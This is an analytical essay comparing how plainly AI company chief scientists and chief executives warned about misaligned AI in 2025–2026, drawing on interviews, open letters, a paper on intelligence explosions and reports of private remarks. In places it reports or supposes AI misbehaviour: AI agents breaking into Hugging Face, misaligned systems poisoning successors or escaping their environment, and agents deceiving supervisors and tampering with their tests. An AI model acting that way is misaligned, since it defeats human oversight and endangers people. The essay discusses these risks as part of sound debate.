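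Amodei replied to Calvin publicly and in detail, listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei's record is therefore some evidence that he is sincere, but Anthropic's training runs are a better guide than his essays to whether it will slow down.

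### The CNN answer

On the weekend of the September essay, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill humans and how likely that was. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week, had written that the people building AI believed this could happen by 2030.

NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but added that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry, not Anthropic. That description of Coxon's criticism is at best half right, so Amodei was agreeing with a gentler version of it. Coxon did write that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, but he also wrote, about OpenAI and Anthropic, that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

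He then declined to give a number. He said he used to give "unconditional probabilities", meaning overall chances whatever people do in the meantime, because they were an easy way to express himself. His earlier figure of 25 per cent was one of these. He now preferred to talk about paths, and said the chance of disaster was very low on the right path but could be higher than 10 per cent on the wrong one.

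An example with invented figures shows why this might be more helpful. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent if companies slow down together and 18 per cent if they race, and that both are equally likely. The overall chance is then the average, 10 per cent. The two separate figures show that slowing down would remove most of the danger, but somebody who hears only "10 per cent" may think the risk is fixed, like the odds in a lottery. Amodei made this point to Cooper when he said that a 10 per cent chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice".

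Amodei (2026) made the argument again in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he had rejected the idea of "grim cosmic dice" since long before he founded Anthropic, because people's choices determine how large the risk is. He may well be right, since fatalism is a bad guide to policy and a lawmaker can't tell from a single figure which law to pass.

But the overall figure in the example comes from the conditional ones, and Amodei didn't give those either. A surgeon can reasonably tell a patient that the odds depend on whether the patient stops smoking, but should then be able to give the odds for smokers and for non-smokers, or at least a rough range. With only "very low" and "even higher than that", the patient would still have to guess. Legg did offer a range in 2011, though it was wide.

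Amodei also did not say how likely the industry is to take each path. A choice he will help make is hard to predict, and a pessimistic forecast might discourage the cooperation he wants. However, few people know more about how AI companies behave, and he had just published an essay saying that they were moving too fast. If the industry was on the wrong path that September, the higher probability was the relevant one.

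His paths also involve different dangers. According to Hindustan Times, he told Cooper that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology, which would also make the chance of things going wrong very high. That danger comes from who controls AI, while the danger of going too fast comes largely from AI that nobody controls. A probability that covers both, conditional or not, gives little information about misalignment in particular.

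Amodei partly answered Cooper's question. He said there was "some chance that things will go wrong" but that it was "not all that high", which is an unconditional estimate, though not a number. It is more reassuring than 25 per cent, and it is hard to reconcile with how warmly he agreed with Coxon. Either his estimate had fallen, which would be surprising in the summer of the Hugging Face attack, or he was describing the same estimate in softer language.

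Some of the coverage made Amodei sound blunter than he was. The full headline of International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could* ends with "This Decade", but the date came from Coxon, and Amodei's quoted answer doesn't include one. He was harsher that weekend when he told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That is an unusual accusation for a chief executive to make, though it blames the industry as a whole.

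### Does Anthropic reverse the pattern?

No two statements by Kaplan and Amodei are perfectly comparable. Amodei's January essay came out close to Kaplan's Guardian interview, but Amodei had 20,000 words and could revise them. The CNN interview is closer in form, but it took place nine months later, after the Hugging Face attack.

| Marker | Kaplan, Guardian, December 2025 | Amodei, essay, January 2026 | Amodei, CNN, September 2026 |
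|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Yes: AI trains its successors with nobody involved | Yes: several ways for training to go wrong | In part: the industry moves too fast |
| Worst outcome | In part: people might lose control | Yes: AI might exterminate humanity | In part: mostly agrees with Coxon |
| Number or date | Yes: a decision between 2027 and 2030 | In part: dates for the technology | No: declines to give a figure |
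| Own company lacks a solution | No: optimistic about alignment | In part: Claude's misbehaviour and the limits of testing | No |
| Costly request | No | In part: disclosure laws | Yes: an industry-wide slowdown |

Amodei's essay is starker than Kaplan's interview, mainly because it describes extinction and discusses Claude's failures. The two men's interviews are much closer in bluntness. Kaplan explained better what could go wrong and when, while Amodei asked for more. Kaplan might also have asked for a slowdown if he had been the one on CNN that weekend.

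Kaplan was arguably the first of the two to present whether to let AI train itself as the most important decision. Amodei wrote in January that this loop had already started and might be only one or two years from running without people. In November, after Kaplan had raised the question publicly, Amodei proposed legal "speed limits" to keep the loop from reaching that point. He still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

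Amodei gave longer, starker and more frequent warnings than Kaplan, with major essays in January, June, September and November of 2026. Anthropic therefore reverses the expected pattern, but this may have more to do with Amodei than with chief executives in general. Like Kaplan, he is a scientist. He started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. Kaplan's statement to the Senate cites a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences that Amodei wrote with Legg and others.

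Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and is junior to both Kaplan and Amodei, made the bluntest statement from the company that September. He wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

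## Does the pattern hold across the rest of the industry?

Hubinger is neither a chief scientist nor a chief executive, so his post suggests that bluntness may depend more on the person than on the job. The three companies compared so far each had founders who worried about advanced AI from the start. Meta and Microsoft are a better test because they were large businesses long before anyone asked their leaders about misaligned AI.

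### Meta's two chief scientists

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio later warned that AI could wipe people out. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, disagreed. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines need not have it because people design them. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

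This is blunt in the everyday sense, but it meets none of the five markers, because they measure how plainly someone warns of a danger and LeCun is denying one. His view also suited Meta, which was then releasing its best models for anyone to download. That policy would have been hard to defend if the company's chief AI scientist had thought later versions might escape human control.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once sounded much the same. In a Facebook broadcast in July 2017, he called it "pretty irresponsible" to drum up doomsday scenarios about AI. But in July 2025 he wrote in an open letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He did not say what might go wrong or how, but he conceded more than LeCun had nine months earlier, and for a time he sounded the more worried of the two.

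Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's newer AI lab, takes a different view from LeCun. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies about slowing AI development. In a comment beside his name, he wrote that AI was close to exceeding the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence" and that this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, also signed. In September, Song told The Wall Street Journal that people could no longer monitor AI agents without help from other AI, according to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026).

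Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that Meta itself declined to comment on the letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. So Meta ran against the expected pattern when LeCun was its best-known scientist, but fits it now. The change of scientist explains some of this. Timing may also have mattered, since LeCun made his remark almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Zhao wrote his comment days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

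### Musk, Microsoft and Nvidia

Elon Musk warned about AI long before he ran an AI company. At MIT in October 2014, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In March 2024, about a year into running his own company, xAI, he put the chance of AI ending humanity at around 10 or 20 per cent. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan gave a figure like this in the statements compared above. Musk is also a counterexample to the idea, which Altman's and Sutskever's careers seemed to support, that people become quieter once they have an AI company to protect.

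Musk has a weaker record of asking for measures that would burden his own company. CBS News reported that when he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, he was quietly founding a company to compete with the ones he wanted to stop. A pause would have reduced OpenAI's lead and given Musk time to catch up. His support in July 2026 for Hassabis's proposed testing body, which Gold mentions, is better evidence that he would accept such measures, because the body would test xAI's models too.

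xAI's employees have been much quieter than Musk, at least on this occasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed Pachocki's and Amodei's essays, went through the July letter's signatories and found xAI, by then part of SpaceX, the only leading company conspicuously missing (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Their absence may reflect fear of the boss, a lack of interest or simply the fact that nobody asked them.

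Microsoft fits the expected pattern better. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as Fortune noted at the time. Its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, co-wrote a September 2026 paper that names extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also endorsed Hassabis's testing body, according to Gold. Scott and Horvitz put their names to starker language than Nadella's support for a practical safeguard, but they did so in joint texts, so it is hard to know how either man would describe the danger on his own.

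Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in his July 2026 essay that freely downloadable models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. He also persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting such models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Ten days earlier, Hassabis had proposed testing the most powerful models before release. Both chief executives wrote about the dangers of AI that month, but they wanted quite different things. Huang sells chips to people who build and run AI models, so more models from more developers are good for his business. A leader's warnings may therefore depend as much on what the company sells as on the leader's title.

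Greg Brockman, the technical cofounder who is now OpenAI's president, is hard to classify because he has warned about superintelligence mainly alongside Altman, in the 2023 article they wrote with Sutskever and in their joint interview and proposal of November 2026. These joint statements don't show which of them wanted the stronger wording.

Fewer chief executives sign when a statement asks for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, did not sign (Futurism's *Steves Unite*). Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, said he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to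 sign (CBS News). The ban would have halted a project on which their companies were spending enormous sums.

### Jack Clark

Clark cofounded Anthropic but is not a technical leader. He was a technology journalist, then worked on policy at OpenAI, and his title at Anthropic is Head of Public Benefit.

In May 2026, Clark published one of the most specific forecasts by anyone at an AI company. In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he gave a 60 per cent or higher chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). By this he meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He called it a "reluctant view" because the implications were so large, and wrote that he was not sure society was ready.

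Lermen (2026) cites Clark's forecast alongside one by Pachocki, who expected an AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Both men name the same year, but neither predicts when any harm would occur. Clark gave a probability, so readers can later judge how good his forecasts are, while Pachocki was describing something his company is trying to build.

Clark's forecast weakens one explanation for why scientists might be blunter, that they work closest to the systems. He doesn't train models and based his figure on publicly available information, yet his forecast is at least as specific as anything Kaplan told the Guardian five months earlier.

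### Who signed the July letter?

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that, once AI systems could do AI research, AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

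An early copy of the website lists 1,171 signatories and displays 20 with their employers and, usually, their job titles. The first four are the top scientists at Thinking Machines (a start-up that John Schulman joined after cofounding OpenAI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Amodei is the only chief executive among the 20. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* adds Legg and Sutskever, who signed as the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. All four technical leaders in the pairs therefore signed. Amodei also signed, apparently slightly later than Kaplan, but neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the signatories that the website and the press highlighted.

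There are good reasons to doubt that this is strong evidence that chief scientists are more outspoken. The letter is written as a statement by employees, so it would be odd for a chief executive to sign it. Altman said on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Two weeks before the letter appeared, Hassabis had gone further than it did by proposing a body that could coordinate a slowdown. Pachocki and Kaplan were asking for something their chief executives did not want to stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

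The letter also shows that Altman and Pachocki publicly supported the idea of a slowdown at almost the same time. CNN dates the podcast interview in which Altman said developers might have to slow down to the day the letter was released. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese report from that day, already lists Pachocki as a signatory. Altman looks like the first to raise the idea only if we count from Pachocki's essay, which came out more than a month later.

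The letter is mildly worded. It partly meets the marker for a mechanism, since it explains that automated research could outrun human control. It does not mention extinction, give a date or admit that any particular company lacks a solution. It asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so granting the request would not slow any company down. Mowshowitz thought this restraint was skilful, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. He would have preferred more explicit language about the threat to human survival, but thought the letter went about as far as it could while still attracting those signatories.

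Some signatories had doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked one, The Decoder reports.

### What the signatories wrote in their own words

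Signatories could also add a personal comment. These comments allow an unusually fair comparison because people with different jobs wrote them in the same place, in the same few days and about the same text.

The most senior scientists were measured. Zhao wrote about risks for which society might not be ready. Schulman valued the letter for establishing "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" and hoped companies would start designing these voluntarily. Sutskever, the only chief executive of the three, called the problem real and said it would require unprecedented measures. He added that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse" (*Pacing the Frontier*, in a later copy). None of the three mentioned extinction or misalignment.

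Some lower-ranking employees were more direct. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people must coordinate "to survive". Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote of "catastrophic harms from AGI". Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for misalignment, named both misalignment and misuse and worried that efforts to reduce them would fall behind.

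On this evidence, seniority may matter more than whether someone is a scientist or an executive. The chief scientists sound closer to Sutskever, a chief executive, than to less senior researchers. Hubinger's post also fits this. But only a small share of signatories left a comment, and the website shows only some of those, so the most striking comments may be over-represented.

### The September paper

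Two months later, 22 people published a much starker text, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They consider what would happen if AI took over the work of AI researchers. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a sudden acceleration in which years of AI progress take months or less.

The mechanism is the loop Kaplan described to the Guardian, in which AI builds better AI. A company can run many copies of an AI system, so each improvement also enlarges its research workforce. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a single one could run the equivalent of at least millions once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs.

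Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends largely on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists capture this with a number called r, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles:

- If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady pace.
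- If r is above 1, each round of progress comes faster than the last.

The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much could hinder AI from improving itself. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the evidence is mixed on whether this need would stall the process. Some tasks may resist automation, and training a large model can take three months or more. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, stresses that Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion far from certain.

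The passage on losing control is the most relevant to misalignment. As people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors so that they inherit its goals, or it could escape the environment its developers run it in. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues write, this could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They tentatively expect research projects that last months to be automated by mid-2028, and they want policymakers to consider limits on how far AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Two chief executives made similar proposals about two months later, with Amodei calling for legal "speed limits" and Altman for capability thresholds.

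Five of the authors have ties to leading AI companies: Pachocki, Horvitz, Clark, Song and the economist Anton Korinek. Clark and Korinek list Anthropic as an affiliation. Song is listed under her university, but Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that she is also a vice president at Meta. None of the authors runs one of these companies or works for a Chinese one.

| Document | Technical leaders | Chief executives |
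|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Legg, Sutskever, Kaplan, Scott | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Legg, Pachocki, Kaplan, Zhao, Schulman | Amodei, Sutskever |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Pachocki, Horvitz | None |

The table, which covers only prominent names, seems to show chief executives dropping out as the documents become more detailed. But writing papers is part of a scientist's job, and few people who run large companies have time to negotiate a text with 21 co-authors. Amodei and Altman could also each publish an essay whenever they liked and count on newspaper coverage. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan. This probably made it easier for Pachocki to sign a sentence about extinction, a word he had avoided in his own essay on OpenAI's website three weeks earlier.

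HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun took no part in the paper, though Hinton and Bengio both did. A document that warns of extinction mostly attracts people who already fear it, so we can't tell from its author list how common that fear is.

### How choosing outspoken scientists creates the pattern

The choice of scientists can make them look blunter than chief executives even if there is no difference between the two groups.

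Suppose a separate coin toss decided whether each chief scientist and each chief executive at 20 AI companies was blunt. On average, both would be blunt at five companies, only the scientist at five, only the executive at five and neither at five, so scientists and executives would be equally blunt overall.

Suppose a journalist writing about scientists who warn of misaligned AI picks the ten companies whose scientists are blunt and looks up what their chief executives have said. At five of them the scientist is blunter, and at the other five there is no difference. She finds no company where the executive is blunter because her selection left out the five companies where that is the case. She would wrongly conclude that scientists are generally blunter than executives, even if every fact in her article were true.

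Legg, Sutskever, Pachocki and Kaplan are well known partly for their warnings, so a comparison that starts with them may overstate how bluntly chief scientists speak. A list chosen that way would leave out LeCun, although he held the same kind of job at a company of similar importance. The four pairs may also make chief executives in general look more worried than they are, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement. Still, the choice of scientists should have favoured the claim, and the pairs gave it only patchy support, which counts against a large difference between the two jobs.

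The lists of signatories are selective in another way. Andrew Trask compared the July letter's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduces his figures:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

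Based on rough headcounts, about 96 per cent of these employees had not signed by the first evening. Some will have disagreed, and others may not have heard of the letter or may have worried about their jobs. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. If he is right, chief scientists are prominent on the list partly because the organisers approached them.

No one can fully count the signatories by job either, because 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The large difference between Anthropic and Google also suggests that where people work is closely related to whether they sign.

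Interviews avoid some of these problems because the interviewer decides whom to approach. Lermen cites a 2026 study in which Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities, 20 of whom singled out the automation of AI research as a serious risk. Such worry is evidently common among researchers, but the study has no comparison group of chief executives, so it can't show that researchers worry more than executives do.

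Lists of public figures' extinction probabilities would not settle the question either, because they can include only people who have given a number. Such a list would include Amodei, who has said 25 per cent, but would leave out Pachocki, however worried he is, because he has not given one.

A fairer test would choose the companies before looking at anyone's statements, for instance by taking the developers of the 15 most capable models. Researchers would identify each company's chief scientist and chief executive, gather everything both had said about misaligned AI over the same period, and have readers rate how blunt the statements are without knowing who made them. They would also have to record who had said nothing. LeCun and Musk would both have qualified for such a study in 2024.

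## Do leaders say something different in private?

Even a fairer study would cover only what leaders say in public, which can't explain why two of them sound different. Suppose a chief scientist tells a journalist that AI has a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone, while the chief executive of the same company calls the risks "serious but manageable". The executive may think the danger is smaller, or may privately agree with the 15 per cent estimate but be less willing to tell a journalist. To know which, we would need to hear what they say in private.

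### What Jacob Coxon heard

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also said many senior people, both executives and researchers, soften what they tell journalists to "sound sensible", and that he heard these people "express fear privately".

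If Coxon is right, public statements understate how worried the leaders are. But he accused both executives and senior researchers, so his claim does not show that scientists are franker. If both groups soften their language equally, any public difference between them reflects a difference in belief. Candour would explain it only if executives soften their language more, and Coxon did not say they do.

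He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Only four months of that were at Anthropic, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* describes him as relatively junior. He was therefore well placed to report what researchers said in casual conversation, but less likely to know what Amodei said to Kaplan, or Altman to Pachocki, in a closed meeting.

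Coxon's main addition to the public debate was a report of his colleagues' state of mind. He did not claim to have seen a secret, dangerous system. When a radio interviewer asked what he had seen, he mentioned the speed of progress and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier. He told listeners to assess the arguments for themselves (WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue*). He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

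He had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, so he had nothing to gain from promoting that company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and the slowdown he wanted could make them worth less, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

He later told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues across the industry had privately started to use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He also told the BBC that some were thinking of buying land because they feared instability, and that some of his peers expected the danger within two years (Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*).

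The closest thing to a direct record of these conversations is an exchange on Anthropic's internal chat after Coxon resigned. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that one employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and another replied that this was a good thing. The joke suggests that Coxon had repeated what colleagues often told one another, but it isn't evidence of what the executives say in private.

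Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well (TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026)). So even in his account, some people who sound calm in public are also calm in private.

### Who confirmed his account, and who disputed it

Two of Anthropic's team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with Coxon. Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise AI more capable than they are, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their own technology could wipe out humanity, perhaps within a few years. He added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

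That remark is more useful for this comparison than Coxon's. Among the signatories of the July letter who left comments, the senior scientists sounded calmer than the junior researchers. If senior people are actually more worried, their calm reflects how they choose to speak. But Marks was giving an impression, probably based mostly on Anthropic, whose most senior people include founders who had worried about AI safety for years. Meta or Google may well be different.

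A few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that "for the first time" he was asking himself if things were moving too fast, and that he honestly wasn't sure (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). If he is taken at his word, the worry was new, so he is not a very good example of a leader who hid his concerns for years.

VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". This supports Coxon, although people who talk to journalists about their fears may be more fearful than colleagues who don't. Their reporting also suggests that opinions had changed, so a leader who sounded relaxed in 2025 and frightened in 2026 may have been honest both times.

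Other insiders were scornful of the recent warnings. When the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, some responded with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

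These critics mostly dispute that AI is likely to kill everyone, not that Coxon's colleagues fear it will. The scoffers do show that "the people building AI" was too broad a description. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety research company, objected to treating any of this as new, saying that people had discussed it for many years and that employees "did not wake up last week" thinking AI would kill everyone.

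Jain's point limits how much leaders can have been hiding. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how leading researchers routinely debate and calculate the odds of extinction, and six of the seven people in the four pairs had signed a sentence about it in 2023. If leaders soften anything in public, it is therefore more likely to be how probable or how close they think the danger is. In February 2026, Amodei told The New York Times that avoiding a loss of control was "a complex engineering problem", and that he expected something to go wrong with someone's AI system, though "hopefully not ours". This may be the kind of sensible phrasing Coxon had in mind. But Amodei had publicly described the worst case only the month before, in an essay on how AI might exterminate humanity.

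There are also two reports of chief executives speaking away from the press, and in both the private remarks resemble the public ones. According to NDTV, Altman told employees at a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow its AI development, possibly together with other labs, and conceded that some companies might not agree. He said publicly that September that he wanted to pace the frontier. At a Goldman Sachs conference, Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected Coxon's comments as untrue, according to several people who were there. He has publicly called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". Neither setting was very private, since a chief executive speaking to thousands of employees or a room of bankers should expect someone to repeat his words.

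### People with less to protect

Comparing leaders with well-informed people who do not have to speak for a company is another way to estimate what the leaders leave out. If these people are much blunter than the chief scientists and chief executives, the leaders may be holding back.

Hubinger is only a partial example, because he still works at Anthropic. He gave an estimate of the chance of extinction and admitted that the company had no plan yet to align superintelligence, although he is the person responsible for that work, as Stanciuc pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). In a follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company directed it to this more reassuring post,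 according to Scripps News. Anthropic did not disown Hubinger's estimate. Amodei declined to give a figure when he was asked about the chance of extinction on television that weekend.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade is less unusual among researchers than the reaction to it suggested. Axios reports that researchers debating the odds of an AI catastrophe have put them at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that he did not find an estimate of 10 per cent unreasonable, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

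Paul Christiano went further when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that he was joining the board of its foundation. He warned that rapid progress could very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, and that most people could die, according to The Next Web. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also led the 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, which he wrote with Legg and Amodei.

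In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. Antena 3, a Romanian outlet relaying Business Insider, reports that he thought most people in the room would probably die in an accident caused by AI. He said increasingly capable agents might learn to deceive their human supervisors and tamper with the systems that test them, until they became too powerful to control. He also said nobody had shown that the main current safeguards work. These include using weaker models to watch stronger ones and reading a model's written reasoning.

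None of the seven people makes a prediction this grim in the public statements compared above. Christiano may be more pessimistic than they are, or some of them may privately agree with him. His opinion alone doesn't show which is true, because experts with the same information often disagree.

Leaving a company does not always make people blunt. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but Sutskever, who had led the superalignment team with him, left with a reassuring message. Former employees could also have a lot of money at stake. According to NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, gave up shares worth nearly $1 million because he would not sign an agreement restricting what he could say about the company. Colleagues who signed may have had equally harsh opinions that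 they never made public.

| Speaker | Position in autumn 2026 | Safety specialist? | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Team leader at Anthropic | Yes | Extinction more than 10 per cent likely within a decade |
| Marks | Team leader at Anthropic | Yes | Extinction possible in the next few years |
| Christiano | Board member of OpenAI's foundation | Yes | High risk of an AI takeover within three years |
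| Jain | Founder, formerly at DeepMind | Yes | Fears are old, and experts' views are more nuanced |
| Coxon | Formerly at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | "Strong chance" that everyone dies without a slowdown |
| Clark | Vice president at OpenAI | No | Unsure whether AI is moving too fast |
| Fraser | Data scientist at Meta | No | No real evidence that models will inevitably pursue deadly goals |

The table lists people who made the news, so it can only suggest explanations. Distance from the chief executive does not explain well how bluntly they speak. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI and is the bluntest of the seven, while Fraser is far from the top of Meta and is the most dismissive. Whether they specialize in safety explains somewhat more, although Coxon worked on pretraining and Jain, a safety researcher, sounds measured.

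However, some people may be blunt because of fears that led them into safety work, rather than because of the work itself. Marks wrote that he does safety research because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction, so his fear seems to have come before the job. The same may be true of some chief scientists. Sutskever's bluntest text announced that he would lead a safety team, and he presumably chose to lead it because he was already worried.

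### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced the best record of what any leader in the four pairs said in private. Besides Sutskever's memo and testimony about Altman, it revealed emails from OpenAI's early years as a small non-profit.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that he thought it almost certainly could not. In that case, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and he proposed a kind of Manhattan Project. About three months earlier, he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence on his public blog, so he was at least as blunt about the danger in public as he was with Musk. He told Musk, but had not told his readers, that he was thinking of building the technology himself.

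Sutskever's private and public statements differed more. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, he and Brockman wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, Sutskever told Musk by email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. Sutskever was responding to an article about the risk of AI improving very suddenly. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything might help an unscrupulous person build the unsafe kind.

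This was a serious safety argument, partly about misuse and partly about AI that its makers could not control, and the public did not hear it at the launch. In this case it was Sutskever, the future chief scientist, who was franker in private. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term because it would help with recruitment.

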